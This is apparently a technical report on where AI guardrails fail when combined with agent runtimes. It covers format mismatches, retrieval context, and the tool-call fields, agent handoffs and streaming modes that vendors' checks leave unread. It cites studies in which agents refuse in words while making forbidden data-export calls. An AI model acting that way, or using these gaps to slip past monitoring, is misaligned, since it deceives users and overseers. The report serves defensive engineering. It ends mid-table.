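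Four of the five specialized guardrails raised many more false alarms when the same actions were written as shell commands. TS-Guard's false alarm rate rose even more, by 38 percentage points, on another set of steps from the benchmark its developers use. Writing the calls as Python code had a smaller effect. The results for Claude, Gemini and StepGuard hardly changed.

Of these experiments, this one isolates a format mismatch most clearly, because the action, label and guardrail stay the same while the format varies with the agent runtime. The four guardrails mostly became stricter. They flagged more actions overall, so their misses fell or stayed the same. A builder would probably notice this failure, because the agent would suddenly be unable to do ordinary work. The only clear shift the other way came from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a general-purpose model, which flagged about 6 percentage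 points fewer safe actions on AgentHarm and caught about as many unsafe ones as before.

These results are hard to generalize. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron normally judge whole runs or plans, so they needed adapters, and they performed poorly even on the original calls. TS-Guard and StepGuard both judge single steps, come from the same research group and were trained on structured calls, yet only TS-Guard's results changed. Real shell commands are also much messier than a tool name followed by its arguments.

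A parser of about forty lines in front of the guardrail restores the original verdicts by turning the rewritten calls back into structured ones. This is guaranteed to work for these rewrites because they are reversible, but it would not work for arbitrary code that an agent writes.

A further test replaced the tool call with a sentence describing the action. The guardrails that read free text changed at most 3% of their verdicts beyond the control. The other four, including StepGuard, expect a record with a tool name and arguments, and their software rejected every sentence before the model ran. The experimenters recorded these cases as "not applicable". In a working agent, these checks could not run, so the outcome would depend on whether the runtime fails open or closed. StepGuard's stability under the shell format is therefore little evidence of what happens when its input contains no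 recognizable call.

Runtimes also differ in whether they pass the agent's stated reasoning to the guardrail, and neither choice is best for every guardrail. Removing the reasoning changed AgentDoG's verdict on 12.5% of AgentDojo steps, beyond the changes seen in the control, and about four in five of these changes were toward blocking. Claude became less strict, with about 3 percentage points fewer false alarms and no loss of detection, because the reasoning in that test often repeated the injected instruction.

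Ray ran a similar test on the field that records who wrote an instruction, which matters when a gateway translates between formats. The two records in each of the 123 test pairs contained the same tool call and instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output and so gave the agent no authority to act. A judge with about 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and the smallest judge gave equal scores in every pair.

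Ray's experiment did not include a gateway, but its design shows what would happen if one turned tool results into ordinary user text. The two records in each pair would look alike, so even the largest judge could do no better than chance. The smallest judge would perform no worse than before, because it never used the information that was lost. This kind of mismatch would therefore reduce a better classifier's performance more.

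### Adding retrieved documents

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the user's question before calling the model. A guardrail placed before this step reads only the question, while one placed after it reads both the question and the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this choice on Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and on two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted to act as guardrails.

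The test for input guardrails used 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each question and compared each guardrail's verdict on the question alone with its verdict on the question plus the passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average. Rates for individual guardrails ranged from 3% to 24%, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. On average, 72% of the changes were cases where a guardrail had flagged the harmful question but passed it when the passages were added.

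For output guardrails, the researchers collected 54,179 responses from eight models. Each guardrail judged each response twice, once with only the question and once with the question plus documents, and 8.4% of the verdicts changed on average. The researchers labeled 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse. Guardrails that were stable on inputs were not necessarily stable on outputs. For example, gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable on inputs but the least stable on outputs.

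One retrieved document caused most of the effect, and adding up to ten made only a modest difference, which suggests that text length is not the main cause. Random documents disturbed some guardrails less than relevant documents did, but they disturbed Llama Guard 4 more when it was checking inputs. Two simple remedies, more reasoning effort and a prompt that explained the context, brought only marginal improvements.

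These results do isolate a mismatch between components, because the guardrail is the same in both conditions and only the text that the surrounding application passes to it differs. A question about how to do something harmful is just as harmful with an encyclopedia article attached. Unlike most of the changes in the shell-command experiment, these are mainly misses, so they would raise no alert, and they don't require an attacker. Running the guardrail before retrieval is not always the right fix, because it would then never read the retrieved documents, which can contain injected instructions.

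### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Another mismatch can arise when a guardrail reads a model's text but not its tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time and found that text and tool calls can contradict each other. They gave each model simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and used seven jailbreak scenarios per field. The system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. With repetitions and control tasks, this came to 17,420 usable runs.

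Every model sometimes refused in its final text after it had made a forbidden tool call. In one pharmaceutical case, a model said it had to follow data protection protocols while calling functions to query and export restricted data. This happened in 219 runs even with the prompt that stressed safety. The design has about 4,500 jailbreak runs with that prompt, so the rate is just under 5% if the count covers all of them.

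Two features of the scoring could make the contradiction look worse than it was. The researchers scored the final text only after all tool calls had ended, so a model that retrieved sensitive data, recognized the problem and declined to reveal it would count as contradicting itself. In a third of the runs, a separate rule-based check blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. By the study's definitions, a model that then truthfully reported that it could not continue would also count as contradicting itself. Neither problem affects the researchers' main measure, which is whether a model attempts a forbidden call at all. The rule-based check reduced leaks of personal data for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

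*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested two models on 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Both models always followed the rules when they could only write text. With the same prompts and rules but access to tools, they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases.

Both studies tested the models that drive agents, not guardrails. Ray cites *Mind the GAP* as support for the Llama Guard result, but that result is about how well a classifier recognizes violations, and *Mind the GAP* examines what an agent does. A guardrail that reads only the final answer would miss a forbidden call that had already run, because it would correctly label the polite refusal safe. It would also miss a similar contradiction described in *TRACE* (2026), in which a model's reasoning contains unsafe details but its final answer refuses.

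### Combining checks on purpose

The best evidence that combinations can help comes from systems designed as a whole. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline that detects jailbreaks. A list of text patterns handles the obvious cases. Next, a statistical classifier that needs little compute and relies mainly on word and character frequencies decides the cases it can classify with high confidence. A small neural network, Mamba-130M, receives only the remaining cases.

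The team collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, about 55% of them malicious. They first pooled the prompts and split them at random, so the training and test prompts were similar. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Mamba-130M scored 0.960. The best cheap classifier matched the best of the larger transformers tested at roughly a fifth of the cost.

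On these prompts, a support vector machine and Mamba-130M shared only 23% of their errors, so the second classifier can correct many of the first one's mistakes. Their errors are still far from independent. Mamba's F1 of 0.960 here corresponds to an error rate of about 4% to 5%, so if the errors were independent, it would have been wrong on only about that share of the prompts that the support vector machine got wrong. Assuming independence would therefore exaggerate the benefit of combining them, although the benefit is large.

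Majhi and colleagues tested five variants of the pipeline. On familiar prompts, the lightweight stage decided 80% of cases at close to the best accuracy. It decided up to 95% when the prompts were deliberately misspelled or otherwise altered. The full pipeline cost up to five times less than running the neural network on every prompt. The best classifier depended on the input. On the altered text, a lightweight classifier beat the transformer model Gemma-2B by more than 26 F1 points on a 100-point scale, but the lightweight classifiers did badly on jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources.

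For the unfamiliar jailbreaks, the team trained the classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other five. No lightweight classifier reached an F1 of 0.43. Sending 20% of the prompts to the neural network raised the pipeline's F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. Because 97% of the test prompts are malicious, these scores correspond to catching roughly 28% and 40% of the attacks. The second stage helped substantially, but about 60% of the attacks still passed.

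Part of the remaining problem is how the stages connect. The lightweight classifiers labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so these attacks would never reach the neural network. That figure probably describes the first stage alone, since a pipeline with an F1 of 0.573 must have caught more than 28% of them. The design depends on confident verdicts usually being correct, which was true for familiar prompts but not for these. GuardChain is evidence that combining checks can help, but also that one check can keep attacks from reaching the next. Running both stages on every prompt would close that gap but lose most of the savings.

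*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a system in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialists: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, nonviolent misconduct and social risks. If the router detects no danger, it calls none of them and the system labels the conversation safe. RouteGuard was trained and tested on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples from nine datasets with 15 categories of harm. Three language models gave matching labels for 20,133 of the samples, and human annotators settled the rest.

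The most useful comparisons are with single guardrails trained on the same data and with other routers that used the same five specialists. The "unfamiliar" samples come from two datasets that the developers kept out of training. Category F1 measures how well a system identifies the type of harm in unsafe samples.

| System | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Category F1, familiar | Category F1, unfamiliar |
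|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guardrail on each measure | 89.2% | 84.8% | 71.8% | 46.4% |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 87.1% | 72.2% | 53.0% |
| Same specialists, best other router on each measure | 80.1% | 83.9% | 66.7% | 38.8% |
| Same specialists, weakest router | 71.3% | 79.5% | 55.4% | 19.3% |

On familiar data, RouteGuard has almost no advantage in telling safe from unsafe samples, with accuracy higher by about one sample in 5,160. On unfamiliar data, it gains 2.3 percentage points in accuracy and nearly 7 points in naming the category of harm. But its F1 score for detecting unsafe samples is only 0.2 points higher than that of a retrained Llama Guard 3 (66.3% against 66.1%). Mo and colleagues consider naming categories the main benefit, which can matter when a runtime has to respond differently to, say, a self-harm message and an unauthorized payment.

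In the lower half of the table, accuracy on familiar data ranged from 71% to 89% with the same five specialists, depending on the router. This isolates the router's effect better than the comparison with single guardrails does. If the router picks the wrong specialist, or none, the right one never inspects the input. However, all the parts shared one taxonomy and one training set. Developers who combine guardrails from unrelated projects lack that advantage, so RouteGuard's results are probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

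### The same guardrail in two runtimes

None of these studies tests the same guardrail in two different agent runtimes. Ray comes closest, testing a Gemma-2-9B classifier first alone and then inside a working agent. When the classifier scored AgentDojo's instructions one at a time, it gave an injected instruction a higher risk score than a legitimate task in about 81% of possible pairs. Inside the agent, Ray tried three thresholds on banking and workplace-chat tasks, and none significantly reduced successful attacks. At the strictest threshold on the banking tasks, the classifier blocked 35% of tool calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, and task success fell from 41% to 33%.

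A smaller judge did reduce attacks in the same setup, from 45 to 4 out of 949, but only by blocking 78% of all tool calls. A good score on isolated examples was therefore a poor guide to performance in the agent. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because inside the agent the classifier had to judge tool calls instead of plain instructions, the thresholds differed, and each refusal could change what the agent did next.

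Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to the missing experiment in *Guardian Agent Bench*. They ran agents based on six models through 580 scenarios in the LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara frameworks. Each model's average score differed by less than 4 percentage points between frameworks, and the researchers conclude that the choice of framework matters little. But some gaps were larger within a single type of scenario. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, succeeded in 86% of the email scenarios in LlamaIndex and 69% in LangChain. With so many comparisons, a few big differences could arise by chance, but this one is large enough to be worth checking.

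The researchers added guardrails only in LlamaIndex. These three guardrails checked for mistakes such as missing arguments and skipped tools, not for harmful content. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent's model, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. They are part of a custom extension of LlamaIndex, so repeating the test in LangChain would require a new adapter. Any difference in results would then reflect the adapters as well as the runtimes.

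## Vendors' documentation: which content is checked

Vendors' documentation describes what each component is supposed to inspect. A developer can compare those descriptions with what an agent actually sends and find gaps before running anything, though this can't replace an experiment on one guardrail in two runtimes. Vendors revise these pages often, so any statement about them holds only for a particular date.

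### NeMo Guardrails inside a LangChain agent

Checks in NeMo Guardrails are called rails. NVIDIA's LangChain component runs input rails before each model call and output rails after it. According to its documentation as of 24 October 2026, rails evaluate only the `content` field of a message. When the model requests a tool, the arguments are in a different field, `tool_calls`, which the rails do not check. The documentation gives the example of an agent that puts a social security number in an email. Tool results also bypass the input rails.

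NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, also as of 24 October 2026, gives a separate rule for tool results. Messages from tools are exempt from input rails, and the library treats tool results as trusted by default. The rule about `content` doesn't explain this exemption, because the Chat Completions format puts the text of tool results in a `content` field. A developer who knew only the rule about `content` could reasonably conclude that the rails check tool results.

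On the Paris question the component reads nothing that passes between the model and the weather tool.

| When the rails run | What they read | What they leave unread |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | The user's question | The tool's definition |
| After the first model call | An empty `content` field | The function's name and the argument "Paris" |
| Before the second model call | Probably the user's question again | The temperature |
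| After the second model call | The final answer | Nothing new |

NVIDIA doesn't state exactly what the input rails read before the second model call. They probably read the user's question, because they skip the tool result and a rail that edits its input replaces the last user message.

### How a false alarm leads to a missing check

The empty field after the first model call can also cause NeMo to block a tool call. One of NeMo's output rails, `self_check_output`, puts the agent's message into a prompt and has a language model output yes or no on whether company policy requires blocking it. If the message consists only of a tool call, the prompt contains an empty pair of quotation marks, and some models output yes. The rail then replaces the message with a refusal that has no tool call, which ends the loop, and the user who asked about Paris gets a content policy notice instead of the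 temperature.

For developers who run into this, NVIDIA suggests switching the output rails off, and warns that doing so also removes the safety net for tool results. The whole chain of effects looks like this:

1. The rails read only `content`, so a message with nothing but a tool call looks empty.
2. An output rail mistakes the empty message for a violation and stops the agent.
3. The developer switches off the output rails, and the agent works again.
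4. No rail now reads the final answer, which was the only place where one could have found harmful content from a tool.

The agent still has a guardrail, but it checks only what the user types. It would block someone who asks how to hack into the employee database, which is the documentation's example of a blocked request. A developer who tests the agent with harmful questions would therefore find no problem.

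In its tools guide, NVIDIA names a sample configuration with input rails but no output rails `unsafe_config`. The guide demonstrates the risk with a fake customer database that returns "BOMB ME" as a client's ID. In the expected results, the agent repeats the phrase to the user with no rails or with input rails only, but refuses when both input and output rails are on. The guide gives typical outputs for this one contrived case and no success rates, but the outputs match the documented rule.

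Even with the output rails on, protection is limited. The rails can catch a harmful phrase that the agent repeats in its answer, but not an email that a tool result has led it to send.

NVIDIA improved the documentation considerably before releasing the component. In a draft of 12 February 2026, it advised developers to disable output rails and rely on input rails, with no warning about tool results. The component also ignored any edits a rail made, so if a rail masked a phone number, the agent still used the original text. NVIDIA defended this in the draft as deliberate. By version 0.21.0, the first release with the component, NVIDIA had added the warning, and the component applied the edits. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's changelog, dates that release to 12 March 2026. The warning has therefore been public for as long as the component has, and its wording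 was the same in October. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* give 0.24.1 as the current version on 6 November 2026.

### NeMo's rails for tool calls

NeMo also has newer rails specifically for tools. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, as of 1 October 2026, describes two, which check structure without using a model.

| Rail | What it verifies |
|---|---|
| Tool call validation | The model has named a tool that the developer declared, and the arguments fit that tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts |
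| Tool result validation | The result answers an earlier call in the same request, is the only answer to it, names the same tool, and contains text or a list of content blocks |

Both rails fail closed, blocking the request if there is a violation, a parsing error, a malformed message or an invalid schema. If the model calls `get_weather` without a city, or calls a nonexistent tool such as `delete_database`, the call never reaches the application. These rails should catch some of the faults that Chen and colleagues inserted into their traces, such as calls to nonexistent tools, without a classifier.

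Schema checks do not judge whether the content is safe. If the schema requires only text, an email containing a social security number would pass, as would "BOMB ME" or a web page with a hidden instruction. NVIDIA states that its rail for tool results runs no content-safety check. Because the rail relies on the conversation that the application sends back with each request, it can confirm that a result matches a call in that conversation, but not that the model made the call.

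The engine that runs these rails avoids the false alarms in a better way. It skips the output rails for text when a reply contains only tool calls, but still runs them on the final answer. Developers can therefore have a working agent and still check what it tells the user. The engine still doesn't check what the arguments in the tool calls mean.

These rails work only with the Chat Completions format, not with OpenAI's Responses format or the formats of Anthropic, Gemini and Bedrock. Their engine, IORails, is experimental and off by default, and a misspelled rail name can send the application back to the standard engine, where the tool rails don't run. Even with the right format, the rail for results would block results from a runtime that supplies only the call's identifier, because it also requires the tool's name. The builder would find this out on the first tool call.

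The setting names can cause a subtler mistake, because similar names refer to different content in different products. In NeMo, `tool_output` controls the check on tool calls, which are output from the model, and `tool_input` controls the check on tool results, which are input to it. In the gateway that agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* documents, `toolOutput` means the tool results, which are output from the tool. A developer who assumes that the names mean the same thing in both products will check tool calls instead of tool results, or the reverse.

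None of this checks the content of tool results, but a builder can add such a check. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, which covers NeMo within the company's OpenShift AI platform, warns as of 25 August 2026 that NeMo's chat endpoint is "not a transparent proxy" and may change or drop parts of a request. For tool calling, it suggests that developers call the model directly and use a separate endpoint that only runs checks, which can also receive tool content. Rails that judge content can then read tool results, provided that the builder writes code to extract the text, send it in a form the chosen rails accept, and act on the verdict. NVIDIA's own checks-only endpoint used to return a pass when the requested rails could not run on the messages supplied, but since version 0.24.0 it returns an error.

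### Amazon Bedrock's Converse API

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs models from several companies, and its Converse API gives them a common message format. A developer can attach a guardrail with filters for harmful content, prompt attacks, forbidden topics, particular words and sensitive information. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists which fields the filters evaluate when an application uses tools. This is the list as of 8 November 2026, from the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud:

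| Content | Field | Evaluated? |
|---|---|---|
| Input prompts, system prompts and model responses | `text`, `guardContent` | Yes |
| Tool results that the application returns | `toolResult` | No |
| Tool definitions that the application sends | `description` and `inputSchema` | No |
| Tool-call arguments that the model generates | `input` in `toolUse` | No |

The list applies to every type of filter, so turning on more filters doesn't cover the unchecked content. On the Paris question, the guardrail would check the question and the final answer but not the tool's definition, the argument "Paris" or the temperature. NeMo's LangChain component doesn't check those three items either, although the two products have different makers and formats.

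The table shows that updating an older agent to use proper tool calls can remove a safety check. When an agent pastes tool results into the prompt as ordinary text, Bedrock's guardrail checks them because it evaluates `text`. Switching to proper tool calls lets the model distinguish a tool's output from the user's words. However, it also moves the results into `toolResult`, which the guardrail doesn't evaluate, and every request still succeeds without the check.

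#### Marking one passage changes the rest

Developers can also choose which text the guardrail checks. By default, it checks all the text in the messages. AWS warns that if a developer wraps a passage in a `guardContent` block, the guardrail checks only wrapped passages. A single block in any message has this effect on all the messages.

The documentation describes using this to assess only the newest message in a long conversation, or to supply context that doesn't need assessment. In one example, a user message contains the unmarked instruction "Only answer with a list of songs" and a request for a heavy metal playlist in a `guardContent` block. The guardrail, which has heavy metal as a forbidden topic, blocks the request. Bedrock reports that the guardrail assessed 39 of the message's 72 characters.

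This works well if one person controls the whole request but is much riskier when several projects contribute to it. For example, a developer might add a document-retrieval library to an application that relies on the default. To ensure that the guardrail checks the documents, the library wraps each one in `guardContent`. The user's question has no wrapper, so the guardrail no longer checks it, even though neither the application nor the library contains a bug.

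#### Where AWS's statements conflict

AWS's documentation is unclear about whether the guardrail checks system prompts, which hold the developer's standing instructions to the model. The table lists "Yes" for them. Further down the same page, AWS states that the guardrail does not assess a system prompt unless the developer puts it in a `guardContent` block, and a summary of the possible combinations repeats this. The two later passages are more specific and agree with each other, so it is safer to assume that the guardrail skips an unmarked system prompt. This may not matter if the prompt contains only the developer's own words, but it does if the application also puts user profiles or stored memories there.

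The documentation also contradicts itself about unmarked text in messages. According to the warning about `guardContent`, the guardrail skips such text entirely, but according to a later passage, it may still evaluate the text, depending on the filter. In that passage's example, an unmarked sentence sits between two blocks of text marked for a contextual grounding check, which tests whether an answer follows from a source. A filter for the word "background" would still read the unmarked sentence.

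The two statements might be compatible. In the grounding example, the marked passages are labeled `grounding_source` and `query`, and the API also has a label called `guard_content`. Perhaps passages labeled only for grounding don't change what the other filters check, while other marked passages narrow it. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by setting a filter to block a harmless word.

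As of 1 July 2026, AWS's *converse*, the reference for the command-line version of the API, states that without `guardContent` the guardrail "assesses the entire message". A tool result is one of the blocks inside a message in this format, so "entire" should include it, but the later table excludes it. The reference is for an older version of the command-line tool and may be out of date or loosely worded. Either way, two developers who each consult an official AWS page could build on opposite assumptions about tool results.

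### The same Bedrock guardrail with different coverage

Developers can also call a Bedrock guardrail from outside the Converse API. As of 4 December 2026, agentgateway sends the guardrail the system prompt, ordinary message text and tool results by default, and tool-call arguments if the developer asks for them. The filters and policy can be the same as in Converse, but coverage differs because different software selects the text sent to the guardrail. A developer who moves a Bedrock guardrail from agentgateway to Converse would lose the check on tool results even if the guardrail's settings stayed the same.

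AWS recommends extra checks for the same gap. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, as of 27 August 2026, says that tool traffic is outside the guardrail's scope "by design" and lists the resulting risks. Tools may run with personal data in their arguments, and outside content may influence the agent before any guardrail evaluates it. Misleading content may distort advice, for example on a loan, and one agent may pass bad data to the next. The article also claims that guardrails cover what the model sees, but this is overstated because the model receives tool results, which the guardrail in Converse does not evaluate.

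Its remedy is three checks that call the guardrail separately: on incoming messages before the agent starts, on arguments before a tool runs, and on results afterward. If the check on arguments fails, the agent cancels the call, which can stop an email before it goes out.

The sample code for these checks inspects only plain-text arguments, not lists or nested structures, and only the text blocks of a tool result. That is enough for the two example tools, which take and return text. But the Converse format also allows tool results in JSON, and a developer whose tools return JSON would have to extend the code. Otherwise those results would go unchecked, which is the kind of gap the new check was supposed to close.

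AWS introduced two further options in June 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface for running selected checks at any step of the loop. It returns severity and confidence scores but never blocks anything, so the checks have no effect unless the developer makes the runtime act on the scores. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes moving the checks into a gateway outside the agent's code, where they can evaluate the input to every tool call and the output of every authorized action. Developers don't have to remember to add checks to each agent, but the checks only cover tools the agent reaches through the gateway.

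### What documentation can and cannot show

Documentation is strong evidence that a vendor knew about a gap and disclosed it by a certain date, but weaker evidence of what the software does. NVIDIA stated in version 0.21.0 of its guide that the input rails would block the request "Search for employee records", although nothing in the example's policy forbids it. NVIDIA corrected the query and expected output in the next release, according to the changelog reproduced by GitPedia. AWS's documentation contradicts itself, so at least some of its statements are wrong or incomplete. The agentgateway project reports that automated tests ran every step on its own page in a fresh environment, which is good practice but confirms only those steps.

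A documented gap also doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Whether it leads to a composition failure depends on what the builder expected, which documentation doesn't record. A builder who read the Bedrock table and added a check on tool results has no such failure, while one who never read it may have one without knowing, whether or not it has caused harm. Comparing vendors by their stated limits would also be unfair, because a company that publishes a table of unchecked fields looks worse than one that has the same gap and doesn't mention it.

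The vendors have a good argument that stating a limit and recommending an extra check is sound engineering. No component can check everything, and Garlan and colleagues wanted makers to state what their components leave out. Running one guardrail on all content also has practical drawbacks. AWS points out that a web search brings in text from strangers and needs strict filtering, while a customer database is meant to return personal records. A personal-data filter that suits the search tool could make the database tool useless. Separate checks let the developer choose a suitable policy for each tool and avoid false alarms from unnecessary checks.

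AWS's *Prompt injection security*, as of 25 June 2026, makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an application's input. A database company provides a secure database, and the application's developer has to use it safely. The comparison is fair about the division of labor, since only the developer knows what the tools do. But database developers can use parameterized queries to keep commands and data apart, while a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The page's advice on validation mentions only user input, not tool results.

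The strength of the vendors' argument depends on the extra check they recommend. For Bedrock, AWS recommends checking the tool arguments and results, which otherwise go unchecked, and the check on arguments runs before the tool acts. For NeMo's LangChain component, NVIDIA recommends output rails, which check the final answer after the tools have acted, and then explains how to turn them off if they interfere.

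## Vendors' documentation: when checks run and what happens when they cannot

A guardrail that covers all the right fields can still leave content unchecked if it runs too late or not at all. In the products below, this can depend on which agent is handling the conversation, whether the application streams its answers, which of two settings takes priority, and whether the classifier's server is working.

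### Boundaries between agents

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, one agent can hand a conversation over to another. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in such a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool guardrails cover only the function tools to which the developer has attached them.

Suppose a shop's customer service has three agents. A reception agent takes the user's message, an orders agent looks up and cancels orders, and a writing agent composes the reply. The developer gives every agent an input and an output guardrail, and attaches a tool guardrail to `cancel_order`. A user then asks to cancel an order.

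| Step | What the developer might expect to run | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message reaches the reception agent | Reception agent's input guardrail | Reception agent's input guardrail |
| The reception agent hands over to the orders agent | Reception agent's output guardrail and orders agent's input guardrail | Nothing |
| The orders agent looks up the order with a tool that has no guardrail | Nothing | Nothing |
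| The orders agent calls `cancel_order` | Tool guardrail | Tool guardrail |
| The orders agent hands over to the writing agent | Orders agent's output guardrail and writing agent's input guardrail | Nothing |
| The writing agent replies to the user | Writing agent's output guardrail | Writing agent's output guardrail |

Only two of the six agent-level guardrails run. If the order record contains a hidden instruction, the writing agent's input guardrail won't catch it.

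Testing the agents separately would be misleading. When the orders agent runs alone, it is both the first and the last agent, so both of its guardrails run, but neither runs in the chain. Coverage also depends on the route, since the reception agent's output guardrail runs when that agent answers a simple question itself but not when it hands the conversation over.

The rule for input guardrails is sensible because, as OpenAI's *Guardrails* in the SDK's JavaScript documentation explains, they are for user input, and checking the same message again at every handoff would be slow. Tool guardrails don't work on hosted tools or on the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files, which include some of the most powerful tools an agent can have. A developer who replaces a custom file-editing function with the built-in patch tool therefore loses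 the guardrail on it.

OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Human approval works this way in the SDK. If the developer marks the `cancel_order` tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the cancellation, even when the call comes after a handoff or from an agent nested inside another.

OpenAI also offers a separate library of ready-made guardrails. According to its *Quickstart*, the library's "drop-in replacement" for the SDK's agent checks for prompt injection before and after every tool call, but checks for personal data and jailbreaks only at the agent's own input and output. Someone who installs it to keep personal data out of outgoing emails would still need a check on the email tool's arguments.

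A third-party guard can attach at different points in different programming languages. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* describes a JavaScript version that wraps the function that runs the tool and a Python version that attaches as one of the SDK's tool guardrails. The Python version therefore depends on the SDK's rules for tool guardrails, and the JavaScript version might not.

### Checks on every model call

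NVIDIA's LangChain component avoids some of these gaps because it runs before and after every model call, although it does not check tool arguments or results. Frequent checks can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. When an input rail blocks, the component skips the model call and ends the loop. If this happens on the third call, for example, the agent may already have cancelled an order but will not tell the user that it did.

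The runtime resends the conversation with each call, so if a guardrail checks the whole history, one blocked message will cause it to block every later request. Strands Agents' *Guardrails* says that, for agents using Amazon Bedrock's guardrails, the framework overwrites the blocked user message in the history so that follow-up questions can go through. However, a second guardrail that uses the user's original request as context, or an audit tool that reads the history, would find the replacement text instead. The framework can do the same for the model's output, but this is off by default.

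TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, lets developers set its guardrails to check all messages in the history, only the last one, or the last several. TrueFoundry warns that checking only the last message is unsafe in an agent loop, because one request may add several tool results followed by a user message. The guardrail would also miss results if an agent called three tools at once and the runtime returned the results together, since it would read only one of them. Checking only the last message works well in a plain chat application, where each request adds one message.

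### Streaming

Many applications stream answers, sending text to the user while the model is still writing it. A guardrail that needs the whole answer can't give a result until the model has finished, and by then the user has received almost everything. The developer has to accept a delay, let the user receive unchecked text, or check the answer before it is complete.

The simplest solution is to hold back the whole answer until it has been checked. F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails* describes a platform that scans input and output before a response reaches the application. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, requests sent to its gateway addresses get similar treatment. The gateway holds the full response, checks it and returns it in one piece, even if the application asked for a stream. At the REST API address, it checks a streamed response and logs the result, but the user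 receives the response whatever the verdict. Moving an application from a gateway address to the REST API address could therefore mean that harmful streamed answers are logged but no longer blocked. A test with a harmful prompt would not reveal the change, because Cloudflare blocks harmful prompts at both addresses.

#### Checking in pieces

Some products hold back one or more short pieces of text, check them and then send them on. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for Bedrock's guardrails. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers Bedrock's guardrails in Kong's gateway, gives the example of a 50-token buffer (tokens are the short units of text that models produce). At that size, a 1,000-token answer needs 20 guardrail calls. A 200-token buffer would need only 5, but the gateway would take longer to react to a violation. Kong's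 policy checks only input by default, so the buffer size matters only if the developer has also turned on output checks.

A check that runs on short pieces of text can miss content that spans two of them, such as a credit card number split in half. A sample configuration from NVIDIA uses pieces of 200 tokens with 50 tokens of context. This kind of overlap helps with card numbers, but it helps less with an answer that becomes harmful only when someone reads several paragraphs together.

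The check itself may also change during streaming. A Cisco gateway rescans the text each time it grows by at least 500 characters, but these scans only search for patterns and don't use the language model that serves as a judge. Skipping the judge avoids many slow model calls, but harmful text that contains no listed pattern can reach the user mid-stream. A developer who knows that the product includes a judge could reasonably expect it to check streamed text too.

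#### Sending first

Other products send text immediately while checking it. In the asynchronous mode of Azure's content filter, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream then stops. When Microsoft (2023) announced the mode, it limited access to approved customers because users might receive harmful text before the warning. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* mentions the same risk for the company's guardrails library and recommends streaming only for low-risk applications.

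Algolia, a search company whose platform also runs agents, checks a streamed answer once it is complete. If the check finds a violation, the server sends an event that signals the application to replace the answer with a fallback message. The Vercel AI SDK, a widely used library, replaces the answer automatically, but developers who write their own integration must handle the event themselves. If they don't, the harmful answer will stay on the screen even though the guardrail detected the violation.

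Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes a setup that gives the application even more responsibility. The gateway checks the finished answer, then sends the results in an extra chunk after the marker that ends the stream. The results are for information only, so the gateway doesn't block or retry anything. The application receives them only if the developer turns off strict OpenAI compliance, which is on by default. Otherwise, the guardrail still runs, but its verdict appears only in the logs, if anywhere.

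Portkey's sample code makes this worse. Its function for evaluating the results returns "passed" when there are none, on the assumption, stated in a comment, that the guardrail didn't run. With strict compliance on, however, the guardrail may have run and found a violation. An application that combines the default setting with the sample function will accept every streamed answer. Following the guide's instruction to change the setting avoids the problem, but a developer who copies only the function into an existing application may still have it.

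TrueFoundry skips output guardrails when an application requests a stream. It documents this clearly and suggests turning streaming off if the checks matter. But a security team may write the guardrail policy while an interface designer turns streaming on to get faster replies. The designer can disable the output checks by changing one field in the request, and the policy will look unchanged.

| Product and mode | What the user may receive before a verdict | What follows a violation |
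|---|---|---|
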